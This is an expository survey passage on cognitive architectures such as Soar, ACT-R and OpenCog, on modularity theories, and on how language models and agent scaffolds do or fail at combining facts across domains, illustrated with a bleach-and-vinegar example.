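# Cognitive architectures and cross-domain reasoning: what a general learner needs

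## What the claim says and what a system would need to satisfy it

A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure of a thinking system, made up of its memories, its processes and the rules by which they interact. Researchers have designed such structures for about four decades, and *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives ACT-R, Soar and four others as examples. A domain is a body of facts and skills that people usually learn and use together, such as chemistry or cooking, and cross-domain reasoning draws on more than one. The claim that connects these topics is that a sufficiently flexible reasoning system should be able to take a fact learned in any domain, notice when it matters, combine it with others and act accordingly. This claim has many wordings and no recognised author. Researchers disagree about how to build such a system, how close language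 models come to being one and, to some extent, what the claim means.

### A bleached drain

A man is about to pour vinegar down a kitchen drain to freshen it. He knows from housekeeping that he poured bleach down the same drain ten minutes ago, and from school chemistry that bleach and acid release chlorine, a toxic gas. He also needs a third fact, that vinegar is an acid. The Washington State Department of Health, in *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*, lists it among acid products, along with toilet bowl cleaners and rust removers, and warns that very high levels of chlorine can kill. He has a reason to put the bottle down only if he combines all three facts, since none of them is enough by itself.

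For him to stop, six things have to go right.

1. He has stored each fact. Many people have not. When Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, surveyed 502 American adults through an opt-in internet panel, only 35% picked out the rule against mixing bleach with vinegar, although 82% agreed at least somewhat that they knew how to clean their homes safely.
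2. The facts are in a form that lets them meet. The chemistry lesson may have been about sodium hypochlorite and acetic acid, while the labels under the sink read "bleach" and "vinegar". If nothing connects the two vocabularies, he can write out the reaction in an exam and still pour.
3. He retrieves them unprompted. Nobody has asked him whether vinegar is safe here. His own question was how to get rid of a smell.
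4. He combines them into a conclusion that was in none of them: chlorine, in this kitchen, now.
5. The conclusion changes what he does.
6. He keeps the lesson, in a form wide enough to cover toilet cleaner in a bleached bowl next month and narrow enough that he still dresses salads.

### The same steps in a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Training adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, until it predicts well. When someone runs the model, it produces text one piece at a time from the input it receives. It can therefore draw on two kinds of knowledge. Parametric knowledge is stored in the weights during training, while in-context knowledge is in the current input, which the model can read without any change to its weights. For a chatbot in the man's position, the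 chemistry would be parametric, and the fact that the drain had been bleached would be in-context if he had mentioned it.

A model can combine facts through chain of thought, where it writes out intermediate steps ("vinegar is an acid") before it answers. It can also use latent reasoning, where the network combines the facts internally and outputs only the answer.

It is harder to say whether current systems meet the requirement for retention. A scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, memory and a control loop, can save a note about the drain and feed it back next month. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes this kind of persistence as routine. He distinguishes it from a model revising its own weights as evidence arrives, which he found in no system documented up to early 2026.

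The drain example has a real counterpart. *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar*, published by Futurism, relays a story that was circulating by June 2025, in which a Reddit user asked for tips on cleaning bins. The chatbot suggested hot water, dish soap, half a cup of vinegar and, optionally, some bleach. When the user objected, it immediately gave the correct chemistry. This is one person's account of an older system, but if it is accurate, the system had stored the fact and failed to retrieve it until the user's objection provided a cue.

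Better evidence comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk*, a follow-up test of 53 models found only five that answered correctly across repeated trials. It is hard to believe that the other 48 had no stored knowledge that washing a car requires the car. Yet a right answer proves less than it seems to, since a model with a blanket preference for driving also gets it right. The team therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which one small edit (a couch becomes a lamp) removes the hidden constraint, and measured selectivity:

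S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is the probability that the model picks the action the constraint demands when the constraint applies, and p_R is the probability that it picks the same action when the constraint is absent. In the drain case, these would be the probabilities that the model warns about vinegar with and without bleach in the pipe. A system that always warns scores zero, as does one that never warns. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a constraint that applied, but acted on absent ones in 18% of trials, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, but that figure is inflated because their ratings also decided which scenarios entered the test. One of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored slightly higher than the raters. The requirement that a fact change the action therefore needs a second condition, that the fact leave the action unchanged when it does not apply.

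Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that a network can also store knowledge without using it. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two open models to detect whether a constraint applied, and it was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied in the internal state from a run whose prompt stated the constraint explicitly. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one about 600-fold in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the knowledge is present but fails to reach the decision. This is plausible but uncertain, because a classifier can succeed by detecting differences in wording between two prompts, and two models are a small sample. Their evidence on written reasoning is broader, covering ten models and four prompting strategies, including chain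 of thought. Accuracy where the constraint applied rose by one to four points on average, while the bias towards the cautious answer grew by about 45 points. The main effect of prompting the models to think of prerequisites was to make them assume prerequisites where none applied.

### Three readings of "should"

Whether such results count against the claim depends on the word "should", which can carry a definition, a requirement or a prediction.

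If the claim is a definition, it only states what "flexible" means, and no experiment can refute it. Voss (2002) comes close to this reading in *Essentials of general intelligence*, where he writes that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them appropriately, however little the system starts with. A model that recommends walking to the car wash is inflexible to that extent, but its mistake is not evidence against the definition.

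As a design requirement, the claim is that a system needs a particular component, perhaps a memory that every process can read or a mechanism that brings up stored facts without a query. The requirement is wrong if someone builds a system that does the job without that component.

The prediction is that systems with enough training will learn to do all this, whether or not anyone built in the steps. The car-wash results do bear on this prediction, as evidence about particular models at a particular date.

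Arguments about the claim often go wrong by switching between different readings of it. Someone may start with a prediction but respond to every failed test by saying that the model was not flexible enough. This turns the claim into a definition, so it no longer predicts any results. The opposite mistake is to treat one model's failure as proof that no design could succeed.

### Any fact, or every relevant fact

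The claim also leaves unclear how much a flexible system has to manage. In his online overview *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang (2007) quotes his and Ben Goertzel's description of a generally intelligent system as one with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". They explicitly did not mean a system that solves every problem. Similarly, requiring a system to be able to use any fact is different from requiring it to always use every relevant one.

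No bounded system can meet the stricter standard. A million stored facts make about 500 billion pairs, which a machine checking a billion combinations a second could check in about eight minutes. The drain example needs three facts, and checking every triple would take the same machine over five years. Real reasoners have to leave nearly everything unexamined, and the relevance problem is how they pick out the few facts that bear on a decision. Ideal agents escape this problem only in theory. AIXI, a mathematical model that covers all computable problems, is uncomputable, as its designers acknowledge in the description that Wang reproduces.

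The weaker standard is too easy to meet if one reads it too generously. The chatbot in the bin story would meet it because it used the fact about chlorine once challenged, but the claim also requires a system to "notice when it matters". A sensible standard between the two would require that nothing in the system's structure prevents a fact from bearing on a decision, and that the system finds the facts that matter often enough, and fast enough, for the stakes.

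### Two lists of requirements

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) each list ten abilities that a general intelligence needs. The second explicitly covers what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so. Voss and Bakshi each ask what a system must have to develop such abilities, and their answers differ widely.

Voss was designing a prototype at his company, Adaptive A.I. Inc. He argues that general intelligence needs senses, a coherent store for the data they provide, and outputs that can adapt. It also needs five abilities: to recognise patterns, relate them to one another, learn and perform actions, take in feedback from a goal system, and adjust its own settings. All knowledge and skill goes into one self-organising network, and the system must choose what to attend to because the world contains far more data than it can use. Generality also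 limits how well a system performs a single task. Voss writes that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would not have become champion if it had also been built to direct air traffic and diagnose disease.

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 constraints in eight clusters and examines six in depth: symbol grounding (the tie between a symbol and the thing it stands for), causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission, institutional intelligence, and incentive compatibility, by which he means the ability to reason about agents with private information and rival aims. He presents the remaining 17 as candidates. Set against the six requirements of the drain, the two lists line up roughly like this:

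| The drain requires | Voss | Bakshi |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One network for all knowledge and skills | A persistent world model, under "attentional resource" |
| A common form | Concepts as patterns drawn from the senses | Symbol grounding; representational granularity |
| Unprompted retrieval | Links through which one pattern primes others | Attentional resource, in part |
| Combination | Deduction, listed as later work | Causal reasoning, in part |
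| Changed action | Adaptive outputs and feedback from goals | Emotion and valuation; intrinsic goal formation |
| A lasting lesson | Incremental learning, with pruning | Layered learning; error correction |

Combining separately learned facts is central to the claim, and it is a weak point in both. Voss expects this ability to emerge from simpler pattern processing, which he concedes is controversial. His essay reports no test of it. He sketches trials with a security monitor, a sight assistant and a maze explorer, but says other systems had already done these tasks. He thought the new part was doing them without task-specific programming.

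Voss and Bakshi agree more than one might expect about grounding and about learning that continues in use, but they disagree about embodiment. Voss thinks a virtual world and very limited senses are enough, and cites Helen Keller. Bakshi treats embodiment as a constraint, though he grants that the evidence does not show general intelligence to be impossible without it. They differ most over what is sufficient. Voss thinks a small core of abilities working together is enough, and that the rest can be learned. Bakshi holds that none of his constraints reduces to another, so no single advance, and no amount of scaling alone, can meet them all.

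His argument borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed in 1974 that the kinds studied by a higher-level science can be physically realised in endlessly many ways. Money can be coins, shells or entries in a ledger, so no physical description picks out money as such. Bakshi infers that progress on one constraint will not by itself bring progress on another. That inference is doubtful, because one physical process produced both brains and banks even though economics may not translate into physics. Similarly, a single learning process might satisfy several constraints that have no common definition. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Bakshi specifies results that would count against him, such as a rank correlation above 0.7 between scores for grounding and for causal reasoning, across at least ten families of leading models tested within a year. He does not report having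 run that comparison.

The literature offers three competing views of how to build a flexible reasoner, which correspond roughly to what Wang calls the integrated, hybrid and unified paths. The first is to design an architecture with shared memory and fixed rules of interaction, then fit components into it. The second is to build or evolve specialised modules and connect them. The third is to rely on one general learning process from which the various abilities emerge. Five questions divide these views. Can a network combine facts that it learned separately? Does learning in one subject change behaviour in others? How does a reasoner find the relevant fact without searching through all the others? Can a learner master unfamiliar problems and keep what it learns? And does this kind of flexibility require self-modification, in which a system changes its own program or learning procedure, or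 is it enough to add facts to memory?

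## The case for a designed architecture with shared memory

On the first view, structure makes a system flexible. The system needs a few memories that every process can read and one loop that selects the next step. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for this view, starting from a criticism of psychology.

### Newell's complaint

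In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) highly praised the papers from a symposium of experimental psychologists but doubted that such work would ever add up to a science of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered, from the moon illusion to the ease of recalling the last items on a list. He also listed 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether the mind works in series or in parallel. He guessed that in thirty more years psychologists would have another hundred phenomena and forty more questions, and would have settled none of the questions.

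The problem, Newell thought, was that people can do one task in several ways. Someone counting dots may count all of them, or may stop at five because she knows there are never more. A model of a single mechanism, such as short-term memory, does not specify her method, so a critic can always explain her results by proposing a different one. The models lacked a control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. Newell compared it to the part of a programming language that puts operations in sequence. To work out which programs are possible, one must know how the language orders its operations as well as what they are (add, take a logarithm, store a value). He suggested three remedies: models complete enough to perform the task themselves, a joint effort on one large task such as chess, or, as in cognitive architectures, a single program that reads the instructions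 for many small tasks and carries them all out.

This argument is about theories, and applying it to machines takes a further step. Suppose ten specialised programs each need the others' results. Linking them in pairs takes 45 connections, and an eleventh program needs ten more. If they all read and write one shared memory, each needs only one connection. The larger gain is that nobody has to foresee which facts will be needed together. With a shared memory, whoever supplied the chemistry in the drain example could do so without knowing that it would later be relevant to a kitchen smell.

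Newell developed the programme in a 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. His *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* describes a field with many "microtheories" and a pressing need to integrate them. Herbert Simon, his long-time collaborator, thought instead that general theories could grow out of many separate simulations. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argues that Newell had no adequate answer to the difficulties that beset the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, or to the problem of irrelevant specification. A program has to settle many details that its underlying theory leaves open, and if its behaviour matches people's, those details may be the reason. This is a serious objection to Soar as psychology, but it matters much less to an engineer, who only needs the details to work.

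Newell's book also lists what a theory of the mind must explain, starting with the ability to "behave flexibly as a function of the environment". Anderson and Lebiere (2003), in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, remark that in 1980 Newell had meant computational universality by this, the capacity to carry out any computation that any computer can, though the phrase sounds rather vacuous. A universal machine can run a program that warns about chlorine, but whether it finds the fact in time depends on how its memories and its control loop work.

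### How Soar decides

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building Soar in the early 1980s. It stores most of its knowledge as symbols and if-then rules, and it chooses between operators, which are actions that an agent can take in the world or in its own memory. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a decision cycle with five phases. An agent in the position of the man with the vinegar might go through them like this:

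1. Input. Perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory, which now holds the goal (a fresh drain), the vinegar and the bleach.
2. Elaboration. Every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, all in parallel. Some rules add descriptions, some propose operators (pour the vinegar, flush with water), and some evaluate the proposals by adding preferences, such as "better than" or "reject". These additions last only while their conditions hold.
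3. Selection. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator.
4. Application. The rules for that operator fire and change working memory, for instance by adding a motor command or a request to long-term memory.
5. Output. The commands go to the motor system or to whichever other component has to act on them.

In an ordinary rule-based program, each rule ties a condition to an action, so whoever writes "if the drain smells, pour vinegar" also decides when to pour. Soar uses separate rules to propose, evaluate and apply operators, so a chemistry rule can reject an operator that a housekeeping rule proposed, even if different people wrote the two rules in different years. This is the most direct way the designed approach offers to combine domains.

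Soar often reaches an impasse, where its rules do not determine what to do next. Laird distinguishes three kinds: no rule proposes an operator, several operators compete and the preferences do not decide between them, or the agent has selected an operator but does not know how to carry it out. In each case, Soar creates a substate, a new workspace linked to the original one, and runs the same cycle there to resolve the impasse. If pouring and flushing are tied, the agent can use the substate to look up vinegar in its long-term memory, find that it is an acid, look up acid and bleach, and return a preference that rejects pouring. This breaks the tie, and Soar discards the substate. Soar also plans this way, without a separate planning module.

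Soar then learns from the episode by chunking. It traces which rules and retrievals led to the result and compiles them into a new rule, roughly "if the drain contains bleach and an operator would pour vinegar into it, reject that operator". Next time, this rule fires during elaboration and prevents the impasse. How widely the rule applies depends on the reasoning behind it. If the original workspace already described the liquid as an acid, and only that mattered, the rule will also cover toilet cleaner, but it won't if the reasoning started from vinegar by name. *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a 1995 account of a Soar agent that people taught by instruction, adds that a substate can contain guesses as well as deductions, so chunking can also turn a wrong guess into a rule.

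Laird uses a small puzzle to show how the memories work together. The task is to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw the sister of the person it now names. A Soar agent takes the meanings of the words from semantic memory, its store of facts. It rotates the image in a spatial-visual system, recognises "MOM" using perceptual memory, and returns to semantic memory to find the aunt. It then searches episodic memory, a store of particular experiences that it can retrieve whole, for the latest meeting with her. Each result goes through working memory, where rules use it to make the next request.

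Soar gained some of these stores later. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, recalls that chunking grew out of the power law of practice, the finding that people speed up quickly at first and then ever more slowly. For a time Soar's designers also used chunking to learn facts, which seemed to spare them a new mechanism, but they later replaced this with separate memories for facts. Soar's structure stays fixed while an agent runs, but its designers have kept extending it, which weakens any claim that a small set of mechanisms fixed in advance is enough.

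The impasse mechanism also has a gap. An impasse arises only when the agent cannot choose or cannot act. If a Soar agent's only rule about smelly drains proposes vinegar, the agent selects vinegar at once, and nothing triggers a search for relevant chemistry. The agent in the drain example avoided this problem only because it happened to have two options and no way to choose between them.

### How ACT-R retrieves a fact

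ACT-R, whose designers mainly wanted to model human behaviour, goes some way towards filling this gap. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that it supports spontaneous retrieval: when the buffer for retrieved facts is empty and the most active fact in long-term memory exceeds a threshold, that fact comes to mind unasked. Everything then depends on how active a fact is. In ACT-R's standard equation, leaving out random noise, the activation of fact i is

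A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

The first term, the base level, reflects how recently and how often the agent has used the fact:

B_i = ln(Σ_k t_k^(−d))

Here t_k is the time since the k-th use, and d is a decay rate, usually 0.5. The second term is spreading activation from the context. Each item j the agent has in mind carries a weight W_j, and S_ji is the strength of its link to fact i. An item linked to many facts has a weaker link to each.

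Suppose the man asks himself what he knows about bleach and could recall either of two facts. He used "bleach whitens towels" 4 and 16 days ago, and "bleach and acid release chlorine" 25 and 100 days ago. He has two things in mind, each with a weight of 0.5. The link from "bleach" to each fact has strength 1, the link from "acid" to the chlorine fact has strength 2.5, and "drain" has no link to either fact.

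| | Whitens towels | Releases chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29 | ln(0.2 + 0.1) = −1.20 |
| Spread from "bleach" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total with "bleach" and "drain" in mind | 0.21 | −0.70 |
| Spread from "acid" | 0 | 1.25 |
| Total with "bleach" and "acid" in mind | 0.21 | 0.55 |

(ACT-R measures time in seconds. Using days shifts both totals by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged.)

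He thinks of towels when he has the drain in mind, and of chlorine when he has acid in mind. The context brings to mind what no explicit search did. In ACT-R, this works only if he is already thinking of the vinegar as an acid, because activation spreads a single step, from the items in mind to facts that contain them. In Soar, activation can spread further, so "vinegar" might lead to facts about acids through an intermediate link.

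The example also shows that the formula ignores the harm that missing a fact can do. If he used the chlorine fact 2,500 and 10,000 days ago (about seven and 27 years), its base level falls to ln(0.02 + 0.01) = −3.51. Even with "acid" in mind, its total activation is −1.76, far below that of the towels. Activation estimates how likely a fact is to be useful from how useful it has been, so a warning that someone needs once in a lifetime gets the same low activation as trivia.

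ACT-R also compiles rules. When two rules fire in succession, it can merge them, removing any memory retrieval that linked them. Laird explains that ACT-R gives the merged rule a low priority at first and uses it only after learning it repeatedly, while Soar can use a new rule immediately.

### What the architectures share

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed what they now call the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what ACT-R, Soar and a later architecture, Sigma, have in common. The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and declarative memory for facts and experiences. They run in parallel and communicate only through working memory, except for a direct link between perception and action. At each step, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people, procedural memory selects a single action based on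 the contents of working memory. A stored fact cannot affect reasoning until the system retrieves it into working memory, and the system can retrieve only one fact at a time. Planning and language have no modules of their own, since complex thought consists of long runs of these steps. The model resembles global workspace theory, in which the mind broadcasts selected contents to all its processes.

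In The Conversation, the three researchers point to nearly 50 active architectures and a striking convergence among them. The convergence is real, but it would be stronger evidence if the designers had worked independently. Newell worked at Carnegie Mellon, as did John Anderson, who created ACT-R, and Rosenbloom took his doctorate there under Newell. The researchers also report that the model predicts patterns of communication in the brain more accurately than leading models from neuroscience. That would be independent support, although their article gives no figures for it.

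Soar, a system developed by some of the Common Model's proponents, departs from the model in how it stores lasting lessons. In the Common Model, learning is automatic, a side effect of whatever the system processes. According to Laird, Soar automatically stores all its experiences in episodic memory, but it adds a fact to semantic memory only when the agent deliberately puts it there. Someone therefore has to supply knowledge about which facts are worth keeping.

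ACT-R and Soar also both prevent an agent from reading the activation values that govern its memory, so the agent cannot tell that it half remembers something about bleach. Laird suggests that future versions might let an agent use a fact's activation to judge how far to trust the memory. Access to activation would also give an agent a reason to stop and search when its rules produce only one proposal.

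### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project, also uses a shared store, but he has many different processes work on it instead of a single loop. OpenCog's store, the Atomspace, is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items. It holds facts, goals and skills, along with many of the procedures that change it.

The processes are meant to help one another when they get stuck. *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, a paper by Goertzel and Monroe for a 2017 symposium, calls this cognitive synergy. When one process faces a combinatorial explosion, with too many options and no good way to choose, other processes can generally solve the problem without facing an explosion themselves. One of the paper's examples pairs probabilistic logic with a process that spreads attention through the graph. In the kitchen, logic alone might start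 deriving everything that follows from "this is vinegar". Attention spreading from the recently used items "bleach" and "drain" would leave only a few inferences worth trying.

By contrast, when a Soar agent gets stuck, it runs the same cycle again in a substate. That makes Soar simpler to analyse, but if the cycle is bad at some kind of problem, running it in a substate is no better. OpenCog has more methods to call on, and so more ways for them to interfere with each other.

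Goertzel and Monroe concede that synergy is "tricky" because ten processes may work well together even though no five of them do. If so, a builder cannot judge the design by testing half of it, and a disappointing prototype proves little. This makes the theory hard to refute, but it also deprives the builder of the small successes that would justify continuing. Their paper reports no test of a complete system. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) report that the Common Model's creators saw an earlier design from Goertzel's group as assembling pieces from several architectures instead of identifying what these had in common.

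### Rosie

The best demonstration of the single-loop approach is Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks from a human teacher's instructions in English. According to the article for The Conversation, Rosie has learned 60 puzzles and games and transfers what it learns in one game to another. It also learned to control a mobile robot that fetches and delivers packages and patrols buildings.

Rosie needs few examples because a teacher can tell it directly what it would take many attempts to find by trial and error. A teacher who has explained a concept for one game doesn't need to explain it again for the next, provided that Rosie stored it in a form the second game's rules can use. The article, written by Soar's own developers, does not state how much teaching this saved or which concepts carried over. The transfer it mentions is between games, which are far more alike than chemistry and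 cleaning. Rosie shows that one architecture can learn many tasks while it runs, without anyone rewriting its program, but it offers less evidence that such a system will retrieve a fact from one subject when working on a distant one.

### Objections and replies

The most familiar complaint is that people have to supply the knowledge. A Soar agent rejects vinegar only if someone has told it about acids, and there are more such facts than any team could write down. One response is to teach the agent through instruction, which takes less effort than programming it. Another is to get the knowledge from a language model. The Soar group's publications include a 2022 paper by Kirk, Wray, Lindes and Laird on prompting language models in support of "semi-autonomous task learning", and *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes a way for language models to write Soar rules from ordinary language. The combination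 makes sense because the car-wash tests found that models can have a piece of knowledge and fail to act on it, whereas a rule in procedural memory fires whenever its conditions match. But that is also true of wrong rules, so the main work becomes checking rules rather than writing them.

In *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, Serov (2026) argues that an agent whose designers have fixed its symbols can never analyse what it perceives into anything else, which limits what it can learn. He considers this an instance of the symbol grounding problem, which he says has no general solution. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) makes the related criticism that ACT-R's "procedural" knowledge consists of rules for handling facts, unlike knowing how to ride a bicycle, and that ACT-R does not address bottom-up learning.

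Soar's designers have replied by adding components for spatial and visual reasoning, with an interface to perception. Goertzel and Monroe admit that it is especially unclear whether hypergraphs suit sensory and motor knowledge. They propose using neural networks for perception, recording surprising patterns from those networks as symbols, and feeding the results of reasoning back as guidance. Serov's argument also applies to neural networks, because he thinks that the choice of training data settles in advance what an image can mean. His objection is therefore more useful as a reminder that every approach has to get its categories from somewhere than as a reason to prefer another approach. The designers and their critics disagree about Laird's explicit hypothesis that there are enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how the mind functions. If that hypothesis is false, better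 cameras and interfaces will not be enough to make the architecture work.

A third objection is that a system that turns every solved problem into a rule may slow down, because it has more rules to check in each cycle. A rule saves time overall only if it fires often enough. Suppose that matching one extra rule takes 2 microseconds per cycle and that the rule saves a tenth of a second of deliberation each time it fires. It breaks even if it fires once every 50,000 cycles, which is about every 42 minutes at 20 cycles a second. Most lessons about drains are needed much less often than that, so storing them as rules would slow the system down. Real systems lose less time than in this example because rules with conditions in common can share the work of matching, but rules that rarely fire still slow them down.

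Soar's remedy is to track the activation of learned rules so that, as Laird notes, it can forget those it rarely uses. An agent that still has the underlying facts can work out a forgotten rule again, but only if an impasse prompts it to. A rule against a rare danger is the most likely to be forgotten, and the agent is most likely to discover that loss too late. In the Common Model, long-term memory evaluates the relevance of every stored fact in a single parallel step. A brain may manage that, but a program on ordinary hardware still faces the relevance problem.

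### Language models inside a scaffold

For most of its history this tradition had reliable control and too little knowledge. Language models have vast knowledge and no lasting memory of their own between sessions, which makes the two natural partners. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed a framework called CoALA that describes language-model agents in terms borrowed from Soar and its relatives. An agent has a working memory and long-term memories for facts, experiences and skills. It has internal actions, such as retrieving and reasoning, as well as external ones. And it runs a loop in which it proposes, evaluates and selects actions. Most of Soar has a rough counterpart:

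| Soar | A language model in a scaffold |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The current input, which the scaffold updates at each step |
| Procedural memory | The model's weights and the scaffold's code |
| Semantic and episodic memory | Saved notes, documents and logs of earlier work |
| Decision cycle | Prompt the model, run the tool it picks, add the result to the input |
| Impasse | No standard counterpart |
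| Chunking | Saved instructions or code, in some agents |

In the Common Model, a fact must enter working memory before it can affect anything, so an observer can see which facts led to a decision. A language model's weights fit this scheme badly because the knowledge stored in them can shape an answer without appearing in the text. This can save steps, but the scaffold then controls only the reasoning that the model writes out.

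The lack of an impasse is a more practical loss. Soar reaches an impasse and stops when its preferences do not single out an operator. A language model will nearly always produce some continuation, whether or not it has grounds for one, so the loop continues unless the designer adds a check. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), from a team led at the University of Washington, illustrates the result. When agents running on Qwen3-32B failed, the two most common faults were giving up too early (78%) and making things up (45%), and some runs showed both.

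That team blames the scaffolds, which fix in advance how to divide up a problem. ReAct (2022) alternates reasoning steps with tool calls. CodeAct (2024) has the model write code where ReAct would call a tool. A typical "deep research" agent has a manager that assigns subproblems to searchers, and recursive language models cut a long input into pieces and call themselves on each. All of these work when the task suits the pattern.

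The team's own agent, DOLORES, builds a scaffold for each task. Given a task x, it applies

I(x) = E(m(x))

where m is a language model that writes a short program for solving x, and E is an interpreter that runs the program. The program can contain ordinary code, questions to a language model, and calls to I itself for any part that is still too hard. To find the postcode of "the City by the Bay", for example, the program would ask a model which city that is, store the answer, and hand "postcode of San Francisco" to a new copy of the agent. The nested copies are reminiscent of Soar's substates. They differ in what sets them off, since DOLORES divides a task because the model judges it too large, whereas Soar opens a substate because a decision has failed.

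On four benchmarks with three open models, DOLORES beat the best of four rival scaffolds in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 24.8% on average. Two of the benchmarks require an agent to join facts from invented documents, so it cannot rely on what it memorised in training. On one of them, SynthWorlds, the score with Qwen3-32B rose from 0.281 to 0.346. Many scores are low, so small absolute gains produce large percentages. On Oolong, a test with very long transcripts, the same model's score rose from 0.077 to 0.132, an improvement of 71%. According to the abstract, an 8-billion-parameter version surpassed every 32-billion rival in more than half the settings, but the published scores support this on only one of the four benchmarks.

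DOLORES also used 12.9 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on average, but the extra computing does not explain its lead, at least for Qwen3-32B. When the team gave the strongest rival on each benchmark a matching budget and used voting to pick from its repeated answers, the rival's score changed by at most 0.024, and DOLORES stayed ahead on all four benchmarks.

But much of the flexibility came from people. For each benchmark, the researchers made up two or three representative tasks, talked through how they would solve them, and turned this into five to ten worked examples for the prompt. Without the examples, scores fell by about 70% on average, to below those of every rival scaffold on all four benchmarks. Scores were slightly lower still when a written statement of the principles replaced the examples. The team acknowledges that DOLORES cannot handle a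 new domain that needs very different decompositions until someone supplies them. It also has no equivalent of chunking, so it builds each new scaffold from the same examples, no matter how many similar tasks it has solved. Other agents do add tools or revise their own scaffolds from experience, which is a step towards self-modification.

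## The case for specialised parts

In Soar and related architectures, every process can read one shared working memory. Much of the human mind does not seem to work like that. The second view of flexibility starts from this observation and explains a mind's apparent generality by its many parts, each good at one kind of problem, and some means of connecting them.

### Fodor's modules

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing in towards the line and one with arrowheads pointing away from it. The lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because the process that estimates their length does not use the knowledge that they are equal.

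Fodor, whose argument about higher-level sciences Bakshi borrowed, built a theory on cases like this in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He called such a process a module and gave nine marks of one, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). They include speed (half a second or less), automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and a characteristic way of breaking down. A module needs most of the nine, though not all, and informational encapsulation is close to essential. An encapsulated system can draw only on its input and its own store of information, not on anything else the person knows. This helps to explain speed and automatic operation, because a process with little to consult can finish quickly, and one with no access to a person's goals runs whether she wants it to or not.

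Fodor applied the theory only to perception and language, because he thought that any fact might bear on a decision about what to believe. Even in perception, encapsulation is probably a matter of degree. When a cough hides the first sound of "eel" in "the _eel is on the axle", people hear "wheel", but they hear "peel" if the sentence ends with "orange", so the meaning of a later word apparently affects what they hear. Other apparent exceptions to encapsulation have not held up under testing. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one did, but the difference disappeared when experimenters told them to report only how far away it looked.

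A strictly encapsulated housekeeping module could not stop the man with the vinegar, because it could not use chemical knowledge stored outside it. If he does stop, something other than a Fodor module has combined his three facts.

### A mind made of modules

Some theorists nevertheless argue that reasoning and planning also rely on modules. The best known are Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Their thesis is called massive modularity. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, calls his own version "extremist".

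Proponents of massive modularity can defend it only by loosening the definition of a module. Fodor held that a module can access no outside information, but Carruthers drops this form of encapsulation and requires only that a module cannot access *all* of it. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, define modules by functional specialisation alone. Weakening the definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative about the mind. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers describes the mind as massively, "but by no means wholly", modular.

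One argument for specialised parts comes from evolution. Our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, shelter and mates. Cosmides and Tooby hold that specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have favoured a mind full of them. Carruthers adds that complex organisms evolve piecemeal, which requires parts that can change independently. Critics reply that many parts cannot change independently. An animal's two lungs, for example, depend on the same developmental processes that make its body symmetrical, and brain regions also tend to change size together. The philosopher Richard Samuels raises a more damaging objection. He argues that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well, so specialised knowledge does not require specialised machinery. Even if the evolutionary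 argument holds for brains, engineers do not have to build artificial systems piecemeal.

The argument from computing time applies to machines as well. On this argument, a process with access to everything would take too long, so every workable process must have restricted access. Suppose a system sorts a million facts into 100 modules of 10,000 each and compares facts only within a module. The number of pairs falls from about 500 billion to about 5 billion, and a machine checking a billion a second finishes in five seconds instead of eight minutes. But every skipped pair joins facts from different modules, so if the modules match domains, all the time saved comes from not combining facts across domains.

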